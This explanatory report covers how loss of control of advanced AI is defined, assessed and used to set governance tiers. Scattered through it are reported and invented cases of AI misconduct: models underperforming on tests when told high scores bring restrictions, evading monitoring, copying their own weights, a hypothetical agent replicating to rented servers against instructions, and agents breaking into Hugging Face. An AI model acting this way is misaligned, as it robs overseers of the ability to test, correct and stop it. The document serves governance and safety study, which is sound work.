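# Loss of control of advanced AI: what the term covers, how the risk is assessed and how it sets governance tiers

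## AI agents, human control and risk tiers: the terms explained

Loss of control of advanced AI means that people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Some definitions add that regaining control must be impossible or involve extreme losses. People have worried about this for about as long as computers have existed, but AI companies and governments have only recently begun to count it among the dangers that determine how strictly a company should handle its most capable models. They do this through tiers, which are risk levels defined in advance, each with specified safeguards.

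### Models and agents

A model is a computer program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data and turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes the model from the system that a company builds around it. For example, ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, web access and other parts to the model GPT-5. The distinction matters for control because an operator can quickly switch off web access, but changing what the model has learned takes further training.

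A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write code, summarise a contract and plan a trip. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves the definition that sixteen companies accepted at the summit, under which a model qualifies if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Both definitions are relative, so a model drops out of the class when better ones appear, even though it has not become any safer.

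An AI agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps by using tools, with little human input. Developers wrap the model in software, called scaffolding, that gives it a memory, a browser or a command line and feeds back the result of each action. A chatbot asked how to remove duplicate records from a customer database returns advice, which a person may follow or ignore. An agent given the same job opens the database and deletes records itself, so no person decides whether to act on its output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best systems at the end of 2025 completed about half of software tasks lasting just over two hours, and the length of task that agents could handle had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, any such figure is out of date within a year.

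### What control consists of

Control is the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. The database agent illustrates several ways people exercise control. Its operator instructs it to remove the duplicates and touch nothing else. She monitors it by reading the log of its actions and any intermediate reasoning the model writes out. When she notices that the agent has merged two customers who share a name, she corrects it with a new instruction. If the fault keeps recurring, the developer may have to retrain the model. She can withdraw access by revoking the agent's database password, which leaves it running but unable to reach the records. She can also shut it down, which means ending every running copy.

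These powers depend on one another. An operator can correct an error only if someone has noticed it. Revoking an agent's password cuts off its access to data only if the agent has no other way in, such as a second password it found in a stray file. Shutdown fails if a copy of the agent is running on a machine that the operator does not administer. Timing also matters, because an operator who reads a log on Monday is too late to save records that an agent deleted on Saturday. An operator can therefore lose part of her control while keeping the rest. For example, she can have a working off switch but not know that she needs to use it.

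### Capability, propensity and affordance

An AI system could escape control only if it had the ability to undermine control, a tendency to do so and the opportunity. People often shift from one of these conditions to another when they argue about the risk, so it helps to separate them with a familiar example, such as a nineteen-year-old who has just passed his driving test.

An AI model's capability is what it can do at its best. A test may not reveal this, just as a nervous lap of a car park doesn't show whether a driver can hold a car on the road at 180 kilometres an hour. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full capability during testing. Because elicitation may fall short, a test result is a lower bound on what the model can do.

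A driver's propensity is what he tends to do when he has a choice. He may be able to speed but never do it. The examiner's report is little help in judging this, because almost everyone keeps to the limit while an examiner is watching.

An affordance is a resource or opportunity to act that someone gives an AI model, such as internet access, the right to run code or a payment card. The equivalents for a driver are the car keys, a full tank and an empty motorway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes between access, the channels through which a system can affect the world, and permissions, the actions it has authority to take. It adds criticality, the importance of whatever the system is connected to. The same mistake can do more harm where criticality is high, just as a driver's mistake can do more harm outside a school.

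A crash at 180 kilometres an hour requires capability, propensity and affordance. Parents who hide the car keys change only the affordance, so the protection lasts only until someone finds them. Reassurances about AI models have similar limits. "It could not do that" stops being true as models improve. "It would not do that" depends on propensity, which is the hardest of the three to measure. "It has no way to do that" is true only until somebody connects a new tool.

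Misalignment is a fault of propensity, a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developers or users intend. Here, "pursues" describes a pattern in the model's behaviour and implies nothing about an inner life. One source of misalignment is a goal that only approximates the intended one. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, but did not make the answers right more often. Another source is learning the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The goals "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced identical behaviour during training, so watching the agent then could not have shown which one it had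 learned.

Misalignment and loss of control are different, although people often use the terms interchangeably. A misaligned model that people can observe, correct and switch off is still under control. Control could fail even when a model is aligned with its user, if the user instructs it to remove the safeguards.

### Risk, tiers and thresholds

Risk is the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo that followed an expert meeting convened at Oxford, illustrates how the two trade off. A society might accept an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one, but reject both if the chances rose to 95% and 5%. The nuclear power and aviation industries use estimates of this kind.

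Expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity, is much harder to estimate for loss of control. The possible outcomes range so widely that Caputo and colleagues use it as their example of a risk whose severity is hard to estimate. If experts disagree about the probability by a factor of 100 and about the severity by a factor of 1,000, their estimates of expected harm could differ by a factor of 100,000. A model's tier would then depend more on which expert was chosen than on the model itself. As a fallback, the memo proposes describing representative scenarios, with full loss of control in the top tier and partial versions in lower tiers. If that also fails, the tiers have to be based on capability alone.

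The procedure is much the same whatever the tiers measure. In an invented example, a company names the risk that an agent copies itself onto computers the company does not administer. It defines levels, from an agent that can complete no stage of the process to one that can complete every stage unaided. It sets thresholds, the measurable boundaries between levels, and places the top one at success in one attempt out of twenty. It attaches safeguards to each level before it knows how any particular model will score, because a rule is easier to weaken once a product launch depends on it. The company then tests the agent, which succeeds in one attempt out of thirty and so falls below the top threshold.

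That result is below the threshold, but a cautious company would still classify the model in the top tier because the result falls within its safety margin, the distance below the threshold that allows for error in the test and for later improvement. Caputo and colleagues want wider margins where measurement is poorer and where the tier is higher, and both conditions apply to loss of control. The company might then block outgoing connections and require a second person to approve any new server, or stop the project if no safeguard is good enough. After that it retests.

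A trigger is a finding or event that obliges someone to act. It can be a crossed threshold, a new tool, an incident or a newly discovered way around a safeguard. For this reason, the memo recommends classifying a model repeatedly: before training (using forecasts based on computing power and data), at checkpoints during training, after the final adjustments, and again after release if the model's abilities or the threats around it change.

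Thresholds have two weaknesses. First, setting one is a political decision about how much risk the public will bear, and where no regulator has stepped in, the company whose product is at stake makes that decision. Second, thresholds go out of date. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, describes how the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" in the 1990s, with an initial limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary progress in chips was so fast that officials had to update the limit six times within a decade.

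### The comparison with biosafety levels

Microbiology laboratories have sorted their work into tiers for decades. Boston University's *Biosafety Levels* describes biosafety level 1 as work with well-understood microbes that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults, done on open benches without special containment. Each of the three higher levels adds working practices, equipment and building controls. At levels 3 and 4, for instance, directional airflow helps keep infectious particles out of the rest of the building. A tiered system is appealing for AI because precautions rise with danger and everyone knows the rule beforehand.

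A biosafety level applies to the work, while the microbe has a separate "risk group", though people often confuse the two. BMBL's *Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the standard American biosafety manual, warns that they "correlate with but do not equate to" each other, since the procedure and the skill of the staff also count. The trade magazine Lab Manager likewise notes that one organism can call for different levels depending on what people do with it, in what volume and at what concentration. Applied to AI, this means that a model's tier should depend on its affordances and safeguards as well as its capability.

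The confusion persisted. A draft of the World Health Organization's laboratory manual criticised the "misconception" that a microbe's risk group directly determines the laboratory's biosafety level. The edition published in December 2020 dropped both risk groups and biosafety levels in favour of case-by-case assessment, according to Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021). The AI company Anthropic has since made a similar change in under three years. Its first policy, from 2023, tied levels of capability to required "AI Safety Levels". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls fixed lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid" and asks for arguments that a model is safe.

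The comparison fails in two ways that matter for loss of control. First, a pathogen can't recognise a test, so it grows the same way whether or not an inspector is in the room. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, and that in some experiments they scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would bring restrictions. The young driver and his examiner illustrated this problem for propensity, but here it affects capability too. A model's ability to tell that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. Because of it, a low score may mean either that the model lacks the capability or that it held back.

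Second, better scaffolding can move an AI model into a higher tier without anyone altering the model, whereas a pathogen does not change with the tools it is given. The contrast is not perfect, because the BMBL chapter reports that engineered microbes have turned out unexpectedly virulent, and it treats risk assessment as a continuing process for that reason. But in those cases somebody had changed the organism itself. The purposes also differ. A high-containment laboratory exists to keep the microbe in, while a company builds an agent to work in the outside world, so almost every restriction removes some of the usefulness that justified building it.

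### How the worry entered policy

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, three founding figures of computing, raised the concern in the mid-twentieth century, but for decades mostly researchers and writers discussed it. Rapid progress in general-purpose models revived it. In 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit built around the term "frontier AI", and Anthropic published its tiered policy. The most important step for tiers came in Seoul in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu, promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In the text that AGORA archived, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and each company would set its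 own thresholds with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 countries at the same summit had agreed to work on shared thresholds. The news summary *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* noted that these might cover a model's ability to evade human oversight, which could make loss of control a formal trigger.

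### What an assessor has to decide

Anyone who applies such a scheme to a real model has to answer a series of questions. Their order matters because a vague early answer makes the later ones unreliable.

1. What counts as loss of control, and does the term include cases in which people could regain it?
2. Is the risk credible and serious enough to decide how a company handles the model, given what a false alarm would cost?
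3. By what route could people lose control of this model in this use, and which affordances does that route require?
4. What can the model do at its best, what does it tend to do, and could evaluation awareness have distorted either result?
5. Would the safeguards hold if the model's behaviour worked against them?
6. Which tier follows, with what safety margin, and what must the company then do?
7. Which legal duties apply, and to whom?
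8. Which incident, new tool or new finding would reopen the decision?

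## Choosing a definition of loss of control

Whether a model could cause loss of control depends partly on what the term means, and there are at least ten published definitions. They differ on ordinary cases. Under one definition, any agent that acts against its instructions is out of control, while another applies only if control is extremely costly or impossible to regain.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, searched the AI literature for a shared definition of loss of control and found none. They then looked at older industries and found the term used no more consistently there. In aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path. In car safety it can mean a skid, and in nuclear regulation either a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

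### Ten definitions compared

Some definitions list the abilities that people lose. The best known is in the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for companies that build general-purpose AI models, which defines the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The full passage, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a safety-engineering analysis, also gives possible sources of the risk, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changed goals. Meta's 2026 safety policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, uses nearly the same verbs (direct, modify, contain and shut down), but covers only cases where people cannot feasibly regain the ability to do these things and the system has potential for significant real-world impact.

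Other definitions describe an outcome. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with "no clear path" to regaining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* replaced that phrase with the condition that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda drawn up by scientists from companies, universities and governments, has kept "no clear path". Its 2025 edition, as Stix and colleagues quote it, referred to advanced systems "such as AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) drops that example and expressly includes cases where people passively cede control. A 2025 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai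 sets no condition about regaining control, but requires that the systems pose "catastrophic and existential risks".

The remaining three definitions each take a different approach. In a 2025 report for the research institute RAND on emergency preparedness, Somani and colleagues describe situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) describe a system that has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 lists behaviours that each count as loss of control, including acting contrary to instructions, operating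 beyond the intended scope, altering safety constraints without authorisation and subverting shutdown.

| Definition | Can people regain control? | Control or oversight? | How capable is the system? | Must harm follow? | Does gradual handover count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No condition | Control | No level in the wording, but the Code's safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk | No | Unclear |
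| *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | No clear path | Control | General-purpose, well beyond systems of the time | No | Not in its main scenarios |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Only at extreme cost, or never | Control | General-purpose, well beyond systems of the time | No | Not in its section on loss of control |
| Singapore Consensus 2025 | No clear path | Control | Advanced, "such as AGI" | No | No mention |
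| Singapore Consensus 2026 | No clear path | Control | Advanced | No | Yes |
| RAND | No condition | Oversight | Autonomous and general-purpose | Yes, and potentially catastrophic | No mention |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No condition | Either | Any AI system | Only for the final, catch-all item | No |
| Shanghai statement | No condition | Control | General-purpose | The risk must be catastrophic | No mention |
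| Meta | Not feasibly | Control, tracked through oversight | Potential for significant real-world impact | Not in the wording, but Meta assumes it would | Probably not |
| Institute for Security and Technology | The operator cannot revert the outcome | Control | Any AI system | Unwanted outcomes of any size | Only if the system breaches its constraints |

The "or" in the EU definition is ambiguous. An operator who can't get an agent to follow instructions may still be able to switch it off. Stix and colleagues think that, read literally, the definition could count this as loss of control. But someone who has "lost the ability to walk, talk or eat" has normally lost all three, so the definition could also mean losing every ability it lists. "Reliably" is ambiguous too. The definition gives no failure rate, so it doesn't settle whether a model that follows 999 instructions out of 1,000 is under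 control.

An operator can have control without oversight, for example if she has a working off switch but does not know she needs to use it. Meta nevertheless tracks loss of control through two failures of oversight, which are losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. It reasons that many routes to catastrophe involve one of these failures, and that both are easier to measure than the catastrophes themselves. They seem suitable as an early warning, but a definition based on them would include too many cases, because a broken log server can stop a company from monitoring a model that is still obedient.

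Some authors reserve the term for AI that surpasses human intelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Setting a high capability threshold in the definition is a mistake if the point is to assess models, because testing ought to determine how capable an AI must be before humans can lose control of it.

The disagreement about harm is harder to resolve. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that even an irreversible loss of control over some systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow, because it considers it unrealistic to expect an AI system beyond human control to always perform as intended. The two views could both be true of different systems. But assessors can't confidently apply a definition that requires harm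 until the harm has happened.

None of the ten definitions explains what control is. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control over a machine is then only a means to achieving those goals. Their most useful point is that control always belongs to somebody, at some level. For example, a developer may have lost control of an agent that the company hosting it could still switch off. But their definition is very wide. They accept that people can lose control in this sense to AI far below superintelligence, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time. The definition might even cover a badly run railway, so it is better suited to thinking about society than to sorting models into tiers.

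### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues instead asked what kinds of event people describe when they write about loss of control. They searched 130 works for scenarios that explained in causal detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome. Forty of these scenarios fitted at least one of the definitions in the EU Code, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the 2025 Safety Report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus. Only twelve were concrete enough for the team to estimate the monetary cost of the outcome. Four of the twelve end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involve war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

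The team placed the twelve on a chart with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping the AI system from doing more and also stopping whatever it has already set going. (They compare this to halting a row of dominoes halfway. Standing the fallen ones up again doesn't come into it.) Economic cost serves as a proxy for both, because disasters tend to cost more when they hurt more people and when they last longer. The scale is logarithmic and runs from 0, which is one dollar, to 100, which is $550 trillion:

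position = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Each tenfold increase in cost adds about seven points. The cheapest of the twelve scenarios, at $30 billion, comes out at 71.

From this chart they derived three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
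- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control comes from a 2011 exercise in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies decided how large a loss must be for an event to count as national. They set the threshold for a cyberattack on data at $1 billion, which is about $1.4 billion after adjusting for inflation, or 62 on the scale. Eight of the twelve scenarios are bounded loss of control, and the other four, which involve extinction, are strict. None is a deviation, so Stix and colleagues propose that deviations should not count as loss of control.

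That inference is weaker than it looks, because people write scenarios to warn about disasters and have little reason to write about minor losses. The team has a better argument from the EU Code, which treats loss of control as a systemic risk. Such risks must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and a single deleted database is unlikely to meet either condition.

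The choice of threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. The same American exercise set a threshold of $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Either threshold would classify the twelve scenarios the same way, since the least costly is put at $30 billion, but the category of a real event that cost $500 million would depend on which threshold was used.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits. They describe the boundaries as inexact and cost as an imperfect proxy, and suggest that measures of health or wellbeing might work instead. The cost of extinction is unusually easy to estimate, so extinction may be over-represented. They left out gradual disempowerment because its effects were too uncertain. They also had too little information to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same cost figure for both axes.

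That last shortcut matters most because it gives each scenario's severity and persistence the same score, which leaves the chart with only one dimension. The chart therefore has no proper place for an event that does little damage but can't be stopped, which is an awkward gap for loss of control.

The three degrees are still a useful vocabulary. In its summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research argues that each degree calls for different legal obligations and responses. Treating them alike risks overreaction to minor failures and too little preparation for serious ones.

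### Three invented cases

The differences are easier to see in particular cases. Suppose that all three involve a highly capable general-purpose model.

**The deleted database.** A retailer's operator tells an AI agent to remove duplicate customer records and touch nothing else. The agent deletes the whole database. The operator shuts the agent down within a minute and restores the previous night's backup, but the retailer loses a day's orders, worth $50,000.

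**The rented servers.** A software firm gives an agent a payment card so that it can rent computers for a project. When the project ends, the firm discovers that the agent has been copying itself, against instructions, to servers rented under other names. The agent pays for these servers by doing small programming jobs. The firm closes every account it can find, but more copies turn up, and nobody knows how many there are. The copies have harmed no one so far.

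**The dependent institution.** Over ten years, a benefits office hands its decisions to an AI system, which follows every instruction. The staff who knew how to assess a claim have left. The director can switch the system off at any time, but payments to two million people would stop that day, and training new staff would take years.

| Definition | Deleted database | Rented servers | Dependent institution |
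|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, on a literal reading | Yes | Unclear |
| *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | No | Yes | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Only if recovery is extremely costly or impossible | No |
| Singapore Consensus 2025 | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Singapore Consensus 2026 | No | Yes | Probably |
| RAND | No, the harm is too small | Only if the consequences could be catastrophic | Unclear |
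| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shanghai statement | No | Only if the copies pose a catastrophic risk | Unclear |
| Meta | No | Only if recovery is infeasible and the copies could have significant impact | Probably not |
| Institute for Security and Technology | No, because of the backup | Yes | No |

The database case easily meets the bill's definition because the agent acted contrary to its instructions. Under the Institute for Security and Technology's wording, whether the case qualifies depends on the backup. Without one, the operator could not have reversed the outcome, and the case might well have qualified even though the agent did the same thing. On Apollo Research's scale, a $50,000 loss scores 32, well within the "deviation" range.

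The rented servers are the most troubling case, and a plausible one. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, existing agents can earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. Several of the answers depend on facts that the firm doesn't have. If one hosting company holds all the remaining copies, a phone call could be enough to get them shut down. If the copies are spread across a dozen countries, recovery could be extremely costly. The firm would have to decide what to do before it knew which was true. Apollo Research's taxonomy handles this case badly. If the search for copies has cost $200,000, the event scores 36 and looks like a deviation, which is supposed to be easy to contain.

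If the agent's owner had told it to keep itself running at all costs, it would be following instructions, and most of the bill's list would no longer apply. The 2026 Singapore Consensus would still cover the case, because its definition includes deliberate decisions to release highly autonomous agents.

Even people who use the same definition can disagree about whether the benefits office is a case of loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the 2026 Safety Report's definition and counts overdependence on AI as an "accidental" loss of control. The Safety Report's section on loss of control sets such cases aside as "passive", and the report covers similar ones under risks to human autonomy. For Chin and colleagues, the benefits office would be a fairly clear case of loss of control, because it can no longer achieve its goals if it decides to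 change how it works.

### Misuse, malfunction and gradual disempowerment

Misuse is harm that a person intends. If thieves steal a model and use it to break into banks, the developer has lost control of it but the thieves have not, so someone still controls it. A practical test is whether anyone could stop the system by instructing it to stop. Misuse can turn into loss of control when nobody can do that any longer. The 2026 Safety Report says that someone might design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or in the belief that less human control would be better. The House of Lords Library adds that a designer might want to protect the system from interference.

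Loss of control differs from ordinary malfunction mostly in whether attempts at correction work. The cause is a poor way to tell them apart. Stix and colleagues expect that a malfunction without any misalignment could trigger even a bounded or strict loss of control. Gruetzemacher gives the example of many agents interacting too fast for people to intervene. In the database case, the operator's first attempt to stop the agent succeeded, so it was a malfunction. If that attempt had failed, and then revoking the agent's password had also failed, it would have started to become a loss of control.

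The cause does matter for the response. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, because breaking the connection between systems stops the problem. An AI system that works against recovery may adapt to each measure, so he recommends a planned series of escalating steps.

Gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI systems take over more of the work of running society, is the hardest case to place inside or outside the definition. Kulveit and colleagues set out the idea in 2025. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from human preferences because of the incentives that drive them, even if no AI system rebels. The House of Lords Library mentions decisions too opaque, complex or fast for people to oversee, competition that pushes organisations to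 automate more than they can supervise, and automation bias, the habit of trusting automated decisions too much.

The argument for including gradual loss of control is that it could leave people just as unable to change course as a sudden loss would. Including it is difficult in practice because there may be no single model to test and no day on which control was lost. The benefits office could become just as dependent on five mediocre models as on one brilliant one, and no developer's evaluation would detect that. Meta limits its framework to outcomes whose effects are immediate or impossible to remedy, and accepts that some catastrophic harms may unfold too gradually to qualify.

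Leaving it out seems the better choice for tiers that apply to individual models. But then somebody else has to watch for it, and a low tier for every model in use would not show that the risk is low.

### How the definition affects a tier

A broad definition produces too many alarms. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day and depart from their instructions in one task out of 1,000. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal wording, that is 100 loss-of-control scenarios a day. The company would not reassess its model 100 times a day, so staff would soon learn to dismiss the alarms, including the one about the rented servers. Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf" for this reason and because false alarms would make people doubt the risk itself.

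But a narrow definition can apply too late. If the top tier applies only once control is extremely costly or impossible to regain, the software firm will learn that it has reached that tier after weeks of failing to find the copies. Safeguards such as blocking outgoing connections would have helped before the first copy left. Stix and colleagues add that loss of control may happen gradually, which makes it difficult to identify when it occurred.

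Using different wording for the outcome and the trigger solves this problem. A narrow definition can describe what the top tier is meant to prevent, but the trigger has to be something people can observe earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology offers a scale that could serve this purpose, from level 0, with no warning signs, to level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. But the institute reports that all seven of its warning signs, which include deception and self-preserving behaviour, have already appeared in experiments, research and real deployments. A trigger based only on whether a sign has appeared would therefore be met for everyone, all the time, so a company would also need to specify how frequent or severe the sign must be.

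The EU's three verbs are probably the best starting point for a trigger, because a company can test whether it can do each one. The trigger would also have to specify whose control it means and how quickly they must be able to regain it. For example, it could move a model up a tier if the company's own staff cannot stop every running copy within an hour. The company could run a drill to check this before anything goes wrong.

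## Why loss of control is counted among the risks to govern, and the case against

A company could write a precise trigger for loss of control and drill its staff in stopping every copy of a model, all to guard against something that will never happen. Precautions cost money and delay useful products, so supporters of a loss-of-control tier have to show that this risk deserves the same treatment as risks such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon.

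### The argument for inclusion

The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems are becoming more capable, and people are delegating more work to them.
2. Developers can't yet ensure that a model pursues what they intend.
3. Losing control could do harm quickly, and the harm could be hard to reverse.
4. Most of the people exposed to the risk did not choose it.
5. Competition weakens the restraint that companies exercise voluntarily.

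Growing capability and imperfect alignment alone would make loss of control a reliability problem, which software firms routinely handle without tiers. The prospect of fast and lasting harm would justify a top tier. Lack of consent and competitive pressure are reasons to give someone outside the company a say.

Even some prominent sceptics accept that capability is growing. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject the idea that superintelligence will remake society by itself, but they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When frontier agents wrote research papers for one of their evaluations, expert reviewers rejected the papers. But it is very easy to check whether an attempt to break into a server has succeeded, so the gap is less reassuring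 about loss of control than it may seem. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body that the UN General Assembly established, addresses delegation in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which describes the governance problem as moving from models to agents.

There is also good evidence that alignment methods are imperfect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls alignment an open scientific problem. Early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in the feedback that trains them. Penalising this can lead a model to produce output that evades monitoring instead of doing what its developers wanted. Developers can't rule out loss of control while their methods are imperfect, but the imperfections don't establish how likely it is. The report found too little evidence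 to determine whether today's faults would grow into loss of control.

The premise about fast and lasting harm is the weakest. Nobody has publicly documented a loss of control that people could not reverse. In one laboratory study the Safety Report describes, a model copied what researchers presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to new servers. But the models the report covers could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. The evidence for speed is better. In summer 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), an article on the technology site Techdirt, quotes an investigator's finding that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, which is too many for a few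 people reading logs to keep up with.

The premise about consent is moral, and no experiment could test it. Most people would accept more danger from their own skiing than from a neighbour's chemical plant. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, made the same point about countries in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, where he described a threat that none of the Council's members would choose. The lack of consent is a good reason for outside rules if the risk is large, but it isn't evidence that the risk is large.

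The evidence on competition consists mostly of arguments about incentives and companies' own statements. Bengio told the Council that AI companies say they are locked in a race. The Safety Report notes that organisations may face pressure to cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop. Both points are plausible, although "our rivals would do it anyway" is also a convenient excuse. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, so voluntary restraint has not disappeared, but that number doesn't show whether companies keep to their frameworks when doing so means losing customers.

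### The EU's checklist

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* treats three characteristics as essential to a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The Code also lists six characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic.

| Contributing characteristic | Does loss of control have it? |
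|---|---|
| Depends on capability | Yes. A model would need to plan, evade oversight and resist countermeasures |
| Depends on reach | Partly. Wider use creates more opportunities, but people could lose control of a model that has no customers |
| High velocity | Usually. Agents can act faster than people can read logs, but gradual dependence takes years |
| Compounding or cascading | Plausibly. An agent outside human control could carry out cyberattacks, which are a systemic risk of their own |
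| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Unproven, and partly a matter of definition |
| Asymmetric impact | Yes. One company's failure could harm many others |

Irreversibility needs the most care. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts an event as loss of control only if it is extremely costly or impossible to reverse. An assessor who uses that definition needs no separate evidence of irreversibility, but has to ask whether such an event is likely. The EU definition has no such condition, so the assessor has to show that regaining control would be hard. For the rented servers in the earlier example, how hard it would be depends on where the copies are.

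The essential characteristics also exclude some cases, such as the dependent benefits office, whose problem isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities. Spread at scale is easier to establish for agents. According to the Safety Report, agents built on the same model may fail in the same way, so a fault in one popular model could appear in thousands of businesses at once.

Every company that signs the Code must assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies can't use the checklist to exempt themselves from assessing any of these.

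### Why safeguards against misuse do not cover it

A company can reduce misuse by checking who its customers are, training its model to refuse dangerous requests and closing the accounts of people who keep making them. These measures depend on finding a person with bad intentions, or a request that reveals them. In the case of the rented servers, a respectable firm asked for ordinary programming work, and a more thorough check on the firm would have found nothing wrong.

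The EU Code reflects this difference. Its entries on weapons and cyberattacks refer to malicious actors, while its entry on loss of control mentions none and lists sources within the model itself. The Safety Report likewise classes loss of control as a malfunction. But some safeguards help with both problems. Strong security around a model's weights, for example, makes it harder for anyone to steal them and for the model to send them out.

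Vetting customers also comes too late, because a company has customers to vet only after it releases a model, and by then its own staff may already have given the model tools and let it run code. The Hugging Face break-in grew out of training and evaluation, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Testing whether an agent can break into a computer creates some of the risk being measured, because evaluators have to give the agent the tools to try.

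The Code recognises that companies should manage risk during development. But a signatory can leave its first full risk assessment until shortly before it puts the model on the market, and rely on lighter tests until then.

### What experts believe

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. It gave three main reasons: agents lost track of their progress on long tasks, they could survive attempts to shut them down only in certain laboratory settings, and no system could combine all the necessary skills over a long period in the real world. The report also said that experts disagree deeply about the future. Some think extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous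 behaviour in time.

Other documents repeat the judgement about current systems, which can make it look better supported than it is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the first Safety Report's finding of a "broad consensus" that AI lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still described these capabilities as insufficient, again citing the Safety Report. It also calls assessing this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

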